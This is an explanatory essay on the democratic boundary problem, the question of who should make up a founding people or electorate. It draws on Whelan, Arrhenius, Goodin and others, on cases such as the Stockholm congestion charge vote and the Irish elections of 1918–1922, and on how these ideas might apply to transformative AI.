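# The Democratic Boundary Problem and Who Belongs to a Founding People

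## What the democratic boundary problem asks

In a democracy the people rule, mostly by majority vote. But a majority is always a majority of some group, and someone has to decide who belongs to the group before anyone can count votes. The democratic boundary problem is the problem of saying, on democratic grounds, who should belong. Political theorists call the group the demos, after the Greek word for the people. It consists of everyone entitled to take part, as equals, in a democratic decision. The boundary in the problem's name separates people who have a say from people who do not, although the quarrel is sometimes over a line on a map.

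This difficulty arose in Stockholm in September 2006, when the city held a referendum on whether to keep a charge on cars crossing into and out of its centre, after a seven-month trial. In the city, 53 per cent voted yes, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014). Fourteen of the 25 other municipalities in Greater Stockholm held their own votes, without legal force, in which only 39.8 per cent voted yes, according to *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, a news report published that month by the campaign group T&E. When all the ballots are added together, the charge loses. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) warns against reading much into that total, because the municipalities that chose to vote were generally more hostile to the charge than the county as a whole. Nobody knows how the whole county would have voted.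 The city's result prevailed because the parties in Stockholm had promised to honour it, but more careful counting could not have shown that the city was the right place to count.

Arrhenius recalls in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that many people said at the time that suburban commuters should have had a vote too. But Eliasson notes that residents inside the toll ring paid much more on average than residents outside it and saved less travel time, which makes the case for including commuters less clear. One could use the same facts to argue for a larger electorate or a smaller one. Arrhenius concludes more generally that a democratic method of deciding is not enough, since the group that uses it "also has to be the right one".

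The political theorist Frederick Whelan named the boundary problem in 1983, and other writers call it the problem of inclusion or of constituting the demos. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, had complained in 1970 that nearly all the great philosophers of democracy neglected it. A vote can't settle who may vote, because that vote would need an electorate too, and choosing that electorate would take another vote, and so on without end.

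### Founding and constituent power

Most voting takes place within an existing political order, with a legislature, courts and a register of electors. Every such order has a founding, the act that established it and its rules for membership and decision-making. The founding people are those in whose name the order is founded and whose agreement would make the founding legitimate. They may differ from the demos that the founding creates. For example, a constitution made in the name of a whole nation may give the vote only to men who own property.

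Constituent power is the power to make a constitution, as opposed to the powers a constitution grants, which lawyers call constituted powers. *Constituent power and its institutions* (Colón-Ríos, Hausteiner and colleagues, 2021) traces the modern idea to the French Revolution. Emmanuel Sieyès, its first theorist, claimed in 1789 that this power belonged to the Third Estate, which he defined as the productive part of French society, excluding the nobility and the clergy. The first modern account of constituent power therefore already included a boundary, which Sieyès had drawn by argument rather than by a vote.

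Amending a constitution under its own amendment clause does not count as a founding in this sense. In the exchange that Colón-Ríos and colleagues published, Pasquale Pasquino reserves constituent power in the strict sense for a founding moment that breaks radically with an earlier legal order, typically a colonial or monarchical one. The power to amend is a constituted power because the constitution confers it.

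### Three questions under one name

Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, complain that theorists discuss different problems under the same label, sometimes within a single paragraph. They sort these problems by whether a theorist wants an answer from democratic procedure, from the concept of democracy, or from the reasons for valuing democracy. Confusion also arises because people raise the issue in different circumstances. Who may vote in an existing state, where that state's borders should lie, and who must agree when someone founds a new order are separate questions, and an answer to one may not help answer the others.

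In an existing state whose borders few people dispute, the argument is about who may vote. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, discusses two groups that complicate the usual rule that citizens vote and others do not. These are expatriates, who keep a vote in a country whose policies may no longer affect them, and settled foreigners, who live under a country's laws for years and often have no vote there. Arrhenius asks whether such residents should vote only in local elections or on certain issues, and whether long-established Turkish and Kurdish communities in Germany should have a say in their homelands. Age limits raise a similar issue about political competence, as do small children, future generations and animals, whose interests could enter a vote only through proxies.

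The economist Joseph Schumpeter held that each people must define itself, and that outsiders may disapprove of its exclusions but may not call them undemocratic. Dahl replied, in a passage that Song quotes, that on this view Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. This is a good reply, and it makes the franchise a matter for democratic theory as well as for custom. It also leaves reformers able to work through existing institutions. A legislature can pass a new suffrage law, and a court can strike down an old one. Parliaments that only men had elected gave women the vote.

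Disputes over borders are harder to settle by such means, because the parties disagree about which legislature has the authority. In 1998 the Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland was put to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic, while the people of Great Britain were represented only by their government. Arrhenius observes that an old-style Unionist would have wanted a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would see either electorate as international gerrymandering, though both could be sincere democrats. The choice of electorate mattered, since an estimated 96 per cent of Northern Ireland's Catholics supported the agreement, compared with 52 per cent of its Protestants.

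Secession raises the same difficulty. Should Scots alone decide whether Scotland leaves the United Kingdom, or should everyone in the United Kingdom decide? *Is It Possible to Democratically Determine the Demos Entitled to Secession?* concludes that it is not possible. Yet even in secession, each side usually has an identifiable public authority, though people may resent it. Governments can negotiate a treaty, and parliaments can authorise a referendum and specify who may vote.

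A founding offers no such authority, which makes it the hardest case. *Constituent Power*, by Kalyvas, quotes Sieyès's claim that constituent power "is not subordinated to a previous constitution". If so, no previous constitution can settle who holds that power. Kalyvas adds that those who exercise it become a people only in the course of making the constitution. A founder therefore could not identify them in advance to ask their permission.

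A referendum does not by itself solve the boundary problem, because existing law determines who can vote. In his part of an exchange with colleagues, Joel Colón-Ríos points out that a referendum follows legal procedures, which may admit only people who already meet conditions such as age or residence. The German jurist Carl Schmitt concluded that people voting under such rules act within a constitution rather than make one. Colón-Ríos finds this too strict. He thinks the people do exercise constituent power when voters call a constituent assembly and later accept or reject its draft.

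Even if he is right, the founders have still taken their list of voters from the order they mean to replace. Often this does no harm, as when a country replaces its constitution and nobody disputes who its nationals are. It does serious harm if the old regime drew up the list to keep people out. And if the new order is to cover populations that never shared a state, there is no common list to use.

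None of this makes a democratic founding impossible. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson imagine a monarch who sets fair rules for debate and voting just before giving up power. The people then deliberate under those rules and reach a unanimous decision. It seems perverse to call that decision undemocratic merely because no vote had adopted the rules. The example works well against the demand that every rule come from an earlier vote, but it is less help to a founder, who needs to know which people the monarch should have included among the voters.

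### Domain, constituency and scope

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, thinks that much of the literature goes wrong by treating membership as the only thing to settle. He separates three variables. The domain of a democratic body is where and to whom its decisions apply. Its constituency is the set of people entitled to take part in making them. Its scope is the range of issues it may decide.

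Miller illustrates scope with Oxford City Council, which decides about rubbish collection within the city but not about health services. The people of Oxford have an interest in their hospitals, but this does not mean that the council must control them, or that Oxford is less democratic because it does not. Miller suggests that theorists tend to overlook scope because they have sovereign states in mind and assume that such states may decide anything within their territory. Once there are several levels of government, somebody has to say which level decides what. The principle that fishermen should have a voice on fishing quotas, for instance, does not settle whether to set the quotas locally, regionally or nationally.

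In his account, the three variables ideally align, so that the people who make the decisions are exactly the people who live where those decisions apply, and they decide only matters that properly belong to them. When the variables do not align, a reformer can adjust any of them. In Stockholm, the charge applied to drivers from the suburbs, who had no binding vote on it. A reformer could widen the constituency by counting suburban votes, narrow the domain by exempting suburban cars, or change the scope by moving road charges from the city to the county. A charge that exempted suburban cars might do little to reduce traffic, though. Sweden already had a mixed arrangement, since the charge was legally a national tax and the city had to ask the national government to bring it back.

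Changing one variable tends to disturb the others. Nobody can justify a border, Miller argues, without knowing who will belong to the demos inside it, and nobody can settle the membership without some idea of where the decisions will apply. (Readers who go on to Dahl should know that he uses "domain" for the persons who make up a democratic unit, which is closer to what Miller calls the constituency.)

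The three variables also help explain why a founding is so much harder than a dispute over the franchise. When citizens argue about whether resident foreigners should vote, they can treat the state's territory and powers as given. When they argue about a border, the domain is disputed and the constituency changes with it, but an existing state's powers usually serve as a model. In a founding, all three are unsettled at once. The founders must ask people to agree before anyone has settled where the new order will apply or what it can decide about their lives.

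### Two principles of inclusion

Two principles dominate the debate about who belongs in the constituency. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone subject to a body's binding or coercive power should have a say in how that power is used.

The all-affected and all-subjected principles often lead to the same conclusion. Under both, parliaments were wrong to make laws for women while denying them the vote. The principles lead to different conclusions in a stock example that Miller takes up, in which a state decides to build a nuclear power station close to its border. People across the border would suffer in an accident, so the all-affected principle gives them a claim to take part in the decision. The all-subjected principle, as ordinarily read, gives them no such claim, because the state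 does not govern them and they have no duty to obey its laws. They may still insist, without having a vote, that the builders take their safety into account.

Neither principle was designed for a founding. Miller objects that the all-subjected principle in particular assumes a body that already has a domain and a scope, and addresses only who should have a vote in it. Before a founding no such body exists, and people would be subject to it only in the future.

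Transformative AI would affect people in every country, whereas a power station affects people in only one or two. The term means artificial intelligence that would change economic and political life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most of the people affected have no vote in the places where companies build the systems or where governments regulate them. Yet *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if AI is reshaping the conditions of democratic life, that reshaping should itself be subject to democratic principles. If it amounted to a new political order for the whole world, that order would need the agreement of a founding people, and no world constitution or world register of voters exists to identify them.

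## 1956 to 1983: why no vote can settle who votes

In 1956 the British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings criticized the doctrine of national self-determination, which Woodrow Wilson had championed at the end of the First World War. He wrote that the doctrine seemed reasonable on the surface, because it let the people decide, but was ridiculous because "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people". Luque (2020), in *The “Who”*, suggests that Jennings was perhaps the first to connect this worry with secession.

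Joseph Schumpeter had already offered a way around the difficulty in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He defined democracy as a method in which individuals gain the power to make political decisions by competing for the people's vote. Arrhenius explains that Schumpeter had a market in mind, in which anyone may compete for votes just as anyone may start a textile mill. Schumpeter reached his definition by asking what the states that his contemporaries called democratic had in common. The philosopher Julia Mosquera pointed out to Arrhenius that this approach has a small boundary problem of its own, because someone has to choose whose use of the word counts. The definition doesn't specify whose votes the politicians are competing for, and Schumpeter left each people to define itself.

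Suppose twelve army officers seize a country, announce that they are its people, and agree to settle everything by majority vote among themselves. They debate freely, compete for one another's support and count the votes honestly. By Schumpeter's test the country is now a democracy with twelve citizens, even though several million other people live there and have no vote.

Schumpeter accepted something close to this. He wrote that if Bolsheviks believe nobody outside their party is fit to take part in politics, then party rule does not in itself make the Soviet Union undemocratic. He still called it undemocratic, because the party ran its own affairs undemocratically. A party with honest internal elections would have passed his test while governing well over a hundred million people who had no say. This view gives no way to tell a democracy from an oligarchy whose members vote. It also does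 not help when two groups define themselves so that each claims the other's members or land, which is when people most need an answer.

The Danish jurist Alf Ross treated democracy as a matter of degree that depends partly on how many people may take part in elections. But as Arrhenius points out, Ross measured voters as a share of "the people" and took the people as given. On this measure, a country ruled by twelve officers scores close to zero if its people are all its inhabitants, but gets the highest possible score if its people are only the officers.

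Dahl had such gaps in mind when he complained in 1970 of neglect. His own answer to Schumpeter, about Britain's narrow franchise, assumes that the right group was Britain's adult population. It does not help decide whether Ireland should have been part of the same country. By 1989 Dahl had concluded that democratic ideas give no definitive answer to such questions.

### Whelan's argument

Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democratic theory could not fill the gap on its own. His argument rests on four premises, each hard for a democrat to give up.

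1. Democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so the group has to exist before anyone can use it.
2. A decision is democratic only if the right group made it.
3. Choosing who belongs to the group is itself a political decision, and it binds the people it leaves out as well as those it lets in.
4. Democratic procedure is the only legitimate way to make binding public decisions.

The last two premises together require a democratic vote on who belongs. The first two require the right group to take that vote, so an earlier vote must decide who is in that group, and so on without end. Philosophers call this a regress. Since each vote gets its legitimacy from an earlier one and there is no first vote, no public decision in history would have been legitimate if all four premises were true.

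Few people believe that, so at least one premise must be rejected. Schumpeter in effect denied that there is a right group. Whelan instead rejected the claim that democracy is the only source of legitimacy. He observed that both philosophers and activists presented democracy as "the sole foundation of legitimate government", and he thought the boundary problem showed a limit to what it can do. Acknowledging this limit might usefully moderate claims that he called sometimes excessive.

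In practice, the series of votes always stops at an electorate that people inherited from a conquest, a royal marriage or a colonial map. A defender of democracy might hope to repair this by later asking that electorate to confirm its own membership. The value of that confirmation depends on whether a different electorate would have given a different answer.

### Two towns

Town A's 100 voters are considering a union with the neighbouring town of C. Forty want the union and sixty do not. Of C's 40 voters, 35 want it and 5 do not.

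| Who votes | For union | Against union | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40 | 60 | Rejected |
| C alone | 35 | 5 | Accepted |
| A and C together | 75 | 65 | Accepted |

Town A rejects the union if it votes alone, but the union passes by ten votes if the two towns vote as one, even though no one changes their vote.

The towns might try to settle the matter with a preliminary vote on who should vote. If voters favour whichever electorate gives their own side victory, everyone who wants the union will favour a joint vote, and everyone who opposes it will favour a vote of A alone. A preliminary vote held in A would therefore keep the decision in A by 60 to 40, while one held in both towns would choose a joint vote by 75 to 65. Adding earlier votes on who should take part in the preliminary one would not help, because voters would divide the same way each time and each electorate would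 again choose itself.

This makes the regress worse than it first looks, because holding more votes would not lead to a single answer. The series settles immediately, but on an answer that depends on where it began. Requiring a majority in each town would not help either. That rule would give A a veto, so the supporters of union, who outnumber their opponents across the two towns, would reject it in a joint vote.

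Real voters may be less partisan than this. If six supporters of the union thought that A ought to decide for itself, even if that meant losing, a joint vote would give the decision to A by 71 to 69. A vote in A alone would do the same, and since both electorates now agreed, further votes would change nothing. So a vote on the electorate can sometimes work, here because six people hold a view about who ought to decide. They must have some reason for that view other than the result of a vote.

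Luque makes a similar point with invented figures for Catalonia. He supposes that 51 per cent of Catalans want to secede, while 90 per cent of all Spanish citizens, including some Catalans, are against it. Each side has a majority, and nobody can say which majority should prevail without first saying whether the votes should be counted in Catalonia or in Spain as a whole.

### Territory, nation, consent and interests

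If a vote cannot settle who belongs to the people, a fact such as birth or residence might. The simplest such rule accepts existing states and includes everyone who was born or lives in them. Whelan objected that this gives no guidance when the borders themselves are in dispute. Arrhenius added that it covers only states, although people also want to run clubs, workplaces and international bodies democratically. He also imagined a United States government that plans to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and holds a referendum on where. The fallout will harm Americans if the test takes place in Nevada, and Mexicans if it takes place near the Mexican border on a day when the wind blows south. American voters choose the border by a large majority. If state territory is the right boundary, there is no democratic objection to excluding the Mexicans who will be harmed.

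Nationality is an older answer, and Luque reports that it remains an important one. A nation forms through accidents of language and history before anyone votes, and its members make up the demos. Whelan found nationality, shared culture and natural geography no better as solutions than territory. One problem with nationality is that people disagree about which nations exist. The political scientist Daniel Philpott, whom Luque discusses, says it is virtually impossible to construct a non-arbitrary test of peoplehood based on language, religion, ethnicity or history.

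Consent looks more promising, because if everyone agrees, nobody has to decide whose majority counts. John Locke imagined political society beginning this way, with each member agreeing to join and the majority ruling only afterwards. Philpott's own theory of secession is a similar, modern approach. He stops looking for objective tests of what makes a people and lets a people identify itself by wanting to govern itself. In his view, letting all of Spain vote on Catalonia's independence would make a mockery of Catalan autonomy.

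The political theorist Alan Patten replied, as Luque reports, that Philpott's argument works only where the wish to secede is unanimous. In Catalonia, supporters and opponents of independence live on the same streets, so either granting or refusing it overrides the autonomy of one group. Philpott resorts to majority rule within the territory the secessionists claim. The philosopher Christopher Wellman defends this by arguing that a vote there may leave 49 per cent unhappy, but a ban on unilateral secession could let 1 per cent keep the other 99 per cent in a state they want to leave.

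Wellman's comparison is fair, but all of his percentages are percentages of the secessionists' territory. Luque objects that the dispute is about whether Catalans and Spaniards are two groups or one, so an argument that begins with two groups assumes what it needs to prove. Consent therefore has the same problem as voting. Unless everyone concerned agrees, in which case there is no dispute, someone still has to say whose consent the founders need.

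The remaining proposal, which became the most influential answer after 2005, is to include everyone whose interests a decision affects. Whelan objected that every decision would need its own electorate, since each affects different people, and that somebody would have to decide who was affected before any vote could be held. If the affected people must make that decision too, the regress starts again. Whelan concluded that the proposal was a logical and a procedural impossibility.

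### Ireland, 1918 to 1922

The early history of the Irish conflict, which Whelan discussed at length, closely resembles the two-town example. In December 1918 voters throughout the United Kingdom elected a new House of Commons. Sinn Féin stood for an independent Irish republic and promised not to take its seats in London. The older Irish Parliamentary Party wanted self-government by agreement with Britain, while unionists of several kinds wanted to keep the union unchanged.

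| Area | Seats | Sinn Féin | Irish Parliamentary Party | Unionists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 105 | 73 | 6 | 26 |
| Ulster (nine counties) | 38 | 10 | 5 | 23 |
| The six north-eastern counties | 30 | 3 | 4 | 23 |
| Tyrone and Fermanagh, within the six | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The winning side changes each time the count is narrowed to a smaller territory. In the United Kingdom as a whole, Sinn Féin won 73 of the 707 seats in the House of Commons, about a tenth, and most of the other members opposed an Irish republic. In Ireland, those 73 seats were a majority of the 105, and nationalists of both kinds held three-quarters. In the six counties of the north-east, unionists won 23 of 30 seats. In two of those counties, Tyrone and Fermanagh, nationalists won three seats out of five.

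These seat counts are a rough guide to opinion. Sinn Féin received slightly less than half of the votes cast in Ireland, but it had no opponent in 25 constituencies, so its full support is unknown. A referendum would have given more accurate figures, although nobody seriously doubts that the island would have favoured self-government and that the six counties together would have rejected rule from Dublin.

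Each side then acted on the majority it had. Sinn Féin's members met in Dublin in January 1919 as the parliament of Ireland and declared independence for the whole island. In 1920, the parliament in London passed an act that divided the island and gave the six counties their own parliament. Unionist leaders had accepted six counties rather than all nine of Ulster because 23 seats out of 30 made a safer majority than 23 out of 38. The treaty that Irish and British negotiators signed in December 1921 allowed the northern parliament to opt out of the new Irish Free State, which it did in December 1922, one day after the Free State was established.

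The six counties voted to opt out and remain a separate unit, and the result was never in doubt because London had drawn that unit around a unionist majority. A unionist could make the same complaint about the declaration of 1919, in which members elected by the island affirmed that the island was the unit. The treaty also promised a commission to adjust the border in line with the wishes of the inhabitants, but it did not specify which districts the commission should use to measure those wishes, and the border stayed where it was.

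Unionists and nationalists could each point to a majority that did not depend on fraud, and more elections in either unit would have produced the same majorities. Ireland is therefore good evidence for Whelan's claim that democratic procedure cannot settle a boundary that divides people in this way. It is weaker evidence for his claim that democratic theory has nothing to offer, because there might still have been good democratic reasons to prefer one of the units.

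### Ideals and methods

The best-known reply to Whelan is based on that possibility. Arrhenius (2005), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, argued that Whelan had overlooked the difference between democracy as a decision method and democracy as a normative ideal. People adopt a decision method, such as majority voting in elections, because it serves some goal. They use a normative ideal, a standard of what a good or just society would be like, to judge methods.

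Moral philosophers draw this distinction in arguments about utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. Critics object that nobody can calculate the effects of every action, and that anyone who tried would often choose badly. Utilitarians can accept this and keep their theory. They treat maximum well-being as the ideal and recommend simpler rules for daily use, such as keeping promises and helping people in distress. When there is time to reflect, they judge those rules by how much well-being they produce.

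The same separation changes what follows from the regress. If democracy is only a method, Whelan is right that it cannot pick out its own voters, but according to Arrhenius this is no failing, because nobody should have expected it to. People should decide whom to include by appealing to whichever ideal led them to adopt democracy. A utilitarian would distribute votes in whatever way produced the most well-being. A follower of John Rawls would ask which electorate best protected basic liberties and the worst-off. Arrhenius suggests that territory and nationality, though poor ideals, may be useful rules of thumb in the many cases where nobody disputes a border.

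Arrhenius thinks that Whelan begs the question if democracy is itself an ideal. He prefers an ideal of fairly distributed power, under which people should have influence over the decisions that affect them. A decision can affect people whether or not anyone has voted that it does, though Whelan assumed that somebody would have to vote on who is affected. Arrhenius says that finding this out requires a theory of which interests matter and an investigation of what the decision would do to them. He compares this with how utilitarians argue about what well-being is, since they weigh reasons and evidence and none has proposed to settle the matter by asking which definition would maximise well-being.

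He gives a similar answer to the complaint that each decision would need its own electorate. That requirement would be fatal to a set of instructions for running elections, but an ideal can be useful even if nobody can fully meet it. People cannot measure height exactly, for example, but they still know that some people are tall.

Arrhenius also remarked in 2005 that Whelan's regress obviously ends when everybody is included. He later withdrew this claim, after the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz pressed him on it, because nothing guarantees that the group grows at each step. The example of the two towns supports Rabinowicz. If A votes first, it votes to keep the decision in A, and it would do the same at every earlier stage, never admitting a voter from C.

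The reply faces a more serious difficulty, because democratic ideals do not all imply the same electorate. Some theorists value democracy mainly because it tends to produce correct decisions. They can appeal to a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If three voters judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time, and adding more such voters improves the odds. If each voter's chance is 40 per cent, the majority is right only about 35 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers the odds further. Arrhenius accepts that someone who held this ideal would choose voters by competence rather than by whether a decision affects them. He prefers to treat the search for correct decisions as a means to some other goal, but he does not claim to have proved that it is one. Democratic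 theory therefore contains at least two ideals with different boundaries, and someone would have to choose between them before either could settle a dispute.

### Who applies the ideal

Even if Arrhenius has the right ideal, and under it the voters of C clearly ought to take part, the council of A may disagree. It may apply the same ideal, conclude that the union would make little difference to C, and count only its own residents' votes. People in C could then say that the council is wrong by democratic standards, which they could not say if Schumpeter were right, but the council would still control the vote. Somebody has to apply the ideal, and whoever does so exercises power over people who may reject the result.

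Arrhenius calls the question of who is affected an epistemic one, a matter of finding out the truth rather than making a political choice. This is persuasive about what makes a boundary correct, but less so about who may impose one. Similarly, whether the accused committed a crime is a fact that no jury vote can alter, but a legal system still needs rules about who sits on the jury and when its verdict binds. The regress returns if such rules must themselves have a democratic origin.

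Someone may sometimes have good grounds for setting up an electorate without a mandate from one, as the departing monarch in Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson's example does. Arrhenius points out that if people could introduce a principle justly only by a democratic decision, then nobody has ever been justified in bringing democracy to an undemocratic country, a conclusion most people would reject.

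The monarch's subjects all accept the result, but most of Ireland's elected members denied that the parliament in London, which drew the border, had any right to do so. They would have objected just as firmly if London had consulted a philosopher first. The ideal would not have settled the matter alone either, because Arrhenius treats it as one value among others. Someone who thought the whole island was the right electorate might still have accepted partition to avoid a wider war, and someone who thought it was the wrong electorate might have accepted a united Ireland for the sake of the northern minority.

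In a footnote to his later article, Arrhenius allows that reasonable people will disagree about what counts as being relevantly affected, and he himself considers letting everyone vote on a definition for use in all future decisions. He admits that this is impossible in practice, but offers it as something to approximate, like the imaginary agreements that Hobbes and Rawls used to test political principles.

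### Legitimacy without an earlier vote

Some theorists have taken the regress further than Whelan did and concluded that no demos can ever be fully legitimate. They consider this conclusion useful because it unsettles common assumptions about who is entitled to take part in politics. In *The Demos and Its Critics*, Beckman, Maltais and Hultin Rosenberg (2019) call the underlying idea the demos paradox: the make-up of a demos can never secure democratic legitimacy because no one can decide it democratically. They argue that accepting the paradox makes criticism harder.

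In November 1983 white South Africans voted by about two to one for a constitution that created chambers of parliament for Coloured and Indian voters and none for the Black majority. Anyone who accepts the paradox can say that this electorate lacked democratic legitimacy. But they must say the same of the electorate of 1994, when adults of every race voted, because no earlier democratic vote had settled its membership either. If the lack of an earlier vote counts against every demos equally, it cannot show that one is worse than another, so it has no bearing on whether a particular demos is legitimate.

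The 1983 electorate was illegitimate because it shut out most of the adults whom the constitution would govern, and one can see this without asking who had approved the list. Beckman and colleagues conclude more generally that anyone who endorses democracy must also accept substantial standards for membership that do not depend on procedure. Even Luque, who doubts that democratic theory can determine who may secede, thinks that some ways of drawing up an electorate are more democratic than others. In his example, members of two races live in a territory that might secede, and only one race gets to vote.

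This seems right, and it rules out the most sweeping reading of Whelan's argument, that all electorates are equally arbitrary. But the clearest examples all involve people excluded within an undisputed territory. In 1918 the franchise was the same throughout Ireland, covering most men over 21 and most women over 30, so unionists and nationalists in the north could vote on the same terms whether the electorate was the whole island or only the six counties. The standard used to condemn the South African vote of 1983 therefore gives no reason to prefer the island's 105 seats to the six counties' 30. Choosing between them requires a standard that applies to people on both sides of a proposed border before it is drawn.

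## From 2005: a say for everyone affected

The all-affected principle offers such a standard. It can apply on both sides of a border not yet drawn, because it depends only on how a decision would affect people's interests. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, that everyone must approve what touches everyone alike. Dahl revived it in 1970 as very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but then began to worry about it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should take part in United States elections, because the results profoundly affected his country. Dahl found this troubling but advised readers not to dismiss it as absurd.

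Arrhenius defended the principle in 2005 as an ideal for judging electorates. Robert Goodin, a political theorist at the Australian National University, concluded in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle would include nearly everyone.

### From shared interests to a world electorate

Most existing electorates consist of people who share a territory, a nationality or a history. Goodin thinks these matter to a democrat because people who live close together, or who have a common past, usually affect one another by what they do, and so each has an interest in how the community runs its affairs. But some neighbours have little to do with each other, and some decisions matter more abroad than at home. When the people who share a territory are not the people whose interests are affected, Goodin thinks the electorate should consist of those affected,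 because their interests were the reason for caring about territory.

His example is a fishing quota. A government that limits the catch binds only its own fishermen, but the limit also affects foreign crews, because it changes how many fish are in the sea they share. If only people bound by a law could vote on it, the foreign crews would have no say.

If "affected" means actually affected by the decision, then giving a vote to everyone affected is circular, because who is affected depends on how the vote turns out. Suppose a government must close one of two fishing grounds, northern or southern, and closing either would hurt only the crews who fish there. The register of voters has to be drawn up before the vote, when nobody can say which crews will be affected. If the northern crews vote alone, they will close the southern ground, and the people affected will be the southern crews, who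 had no vote. If the southern crews vote alone, the opposite happens.

Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, finds a related difficulty with causation. On standard accounts, a decision to do nothing causes nothing. A parliament that rejects a proposal therefore affects nobody, and it would follow that nobody was entitled to vote on the proposal.

Goodin's remedy is to count everyone the decision could possibly affect. He compares each possible outcome with the status quo and includes everyone whose position would change under at least one outcome. The northern and southern crews then both have a vote, whichever ground the government closes.

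This still takes the list of options as given, but someone had to draw it up. The government might have closed neither fishing ground and bought up boats, or left the fishing alone and spent the money on a hospital abroad. As Lagerspetz puts it, a dollar or an hour used for one purpose could always have gone to another. If only people who might be affected by the options on the ballot had a vote, whoever wrote the ballot could choose the voters. Goodin therefore extends the principle to every agenda that might have been adopted.

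Under the resulting formula in Goodin's *Democratically Binding* (2011), the people entitled to take part are those who will probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". The word "probably" applies to the effect and not to the decision. The foreign hospital's patients qualify if the hospital would probably affect them once parliament paid for it, however unlikely parliament is to pay. Almost everyone in the world would gain or lose from something a given government might do. So Goodin concluded in 2007, in a passage that Lagerspetz quotes, that the ideal arrangement would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

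The argument against counting only actual effects is hard to answer, but the step from the options on the ballot to every possible agenda is easier to resist, because one could count some unrealized options without counting them all. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, finds both the usual version and Goodin's implausible and proposes one in between, in which the demos includes everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. This avoids the circle, because anyone can look up a state's powers before a vote.

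The proposal may exclude fewer people than it first appears to. For example, the parliament of a rich country has the authority and the money to double its foreign aid, and the recipients would foreseeably benefit. The proposal also depends on a constitution that has already given the state its authority, so it is useful for deciding who should vote in an existing state but much less useful when people are setting one up.

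### Voters with nothing at stake

Whelan had objected that the all-affected principle would require a new electorate for every decision. Goodin's version does not, since the same worldwide electorate would vote on everything. But that electorate would include many people with no stake in a given decision, and one might expect them to outvote the people who do have a stake.

Goodin thinks unaffected voters would do no harm. He assumes that people vote purely according to their interests, so anyone with nothing at stake votes at random. Lagerspetz illustrates this with a decision that affects 1,000 voters but not a million others. About half a million of the unaffected would vote each way, their votes would cancel out, and the affected thousand would decide the outcome.

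But the votes would not cancel exactly. If a million people vote by tossing coins, the gap between the two sides will exceed 1,000 about a third of the time. Even if the affected thousand all agree, they will lose about one vote in six. If they divide 600 to 400, the smaller side will win about 42 per cent of the time. Goodin's conclusion would hold if people whose interests were not affected stayed at home, as Lagerspetz thinks they would if they really voted only on their interests.

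Lagerspetz's main objection is that people also vote out of prejudice, mistaken ideas of their own interests, or dislike of how others live. Even a little of this can change the result. If the unaffected million vote 51% to 49% against what the thousand want, their majority of 20,000 outvotes the thousand, even if the thousand are unanimous. Goodin accepts in a footnote that random voting is an assumption and that non-random votes would be a cause for concern.

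If extra voters were harmless, Lagerspetz adds, a large country could annex a small one without reducing self-government, as long as the new citizens had equal votes. Demands for autonomy or secession within democracies would be pointless. Irish voters in 1918 already had an equal vote in a much larger electorate, and most of those they elected wanted to leave it. Many Irish people evidently thought they had lost something by being included, so a theory of the boundary problem needs to explain when it is wrong to include people as well as when it is wrong to exclude them.

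### Second-best arrangements

Goodin never expected anyone to hold a world vote on everything. In *Democratically Binding*, he says that sovereign states may make it politically impossible and that languages are a further barrier. He adds that attempting it may even be morally undesirable in the world as it is, because people have limited sympathy for distant strangers. In *Global democracy*, Goodin (2010) also warns against judging the prospects for world democracy by the franchise alone. In Britain, for example, the Reform Acts that extended the vote came very late in democratization.

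In the 2007 article, Goodin considers two remedies for the meantime. The first is to limit what a smaller electorate may decide. Unless everyone votes, the voters could decide only the matters in which they have a direct interest. A coastal state would then have no right to set a quota by itself if the quota changed what foreign crews could catch. The second remedy is compensation. The state could set its quota alone, but it would have to pay foreign crews for their losses under a body of law agreed by the whole world. He suggests that such international law may be the closest anyone can come to a world government.

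Both remedies protect outsiders without giving them a vote, and both need someone to administer them. A court has to decide whether a quota affects foreign crews and how much their lost fish are worth. Governments, some of them unelected, make the law that the court would apply. Compensation also works better for lost fish than for damage that people would not accept at any price.

Goodin treats future generations in much the same way. They cannot vote, although nearly everything today's voters do will affect them. Parents can look after their children's interests, but this stops working over longer periods. If everyone has two children and a generation lasts thirty years, a person will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, three centuries from now. (Goodin gives the number as 256, which would be the eighth generation.) Nobody can feel a special responsibility for so many strangers.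 Goodin therefore wants legal duties to the future, which a special commissioner might enforce. He says a majority that ignored these duties would be acting undemocratically. Lagerspetz replies that people who do not exist are not political agents and cannot have a right to take part. Appointing someone to speak for them may lead to better decisions, but he doesn't regard it as participation.

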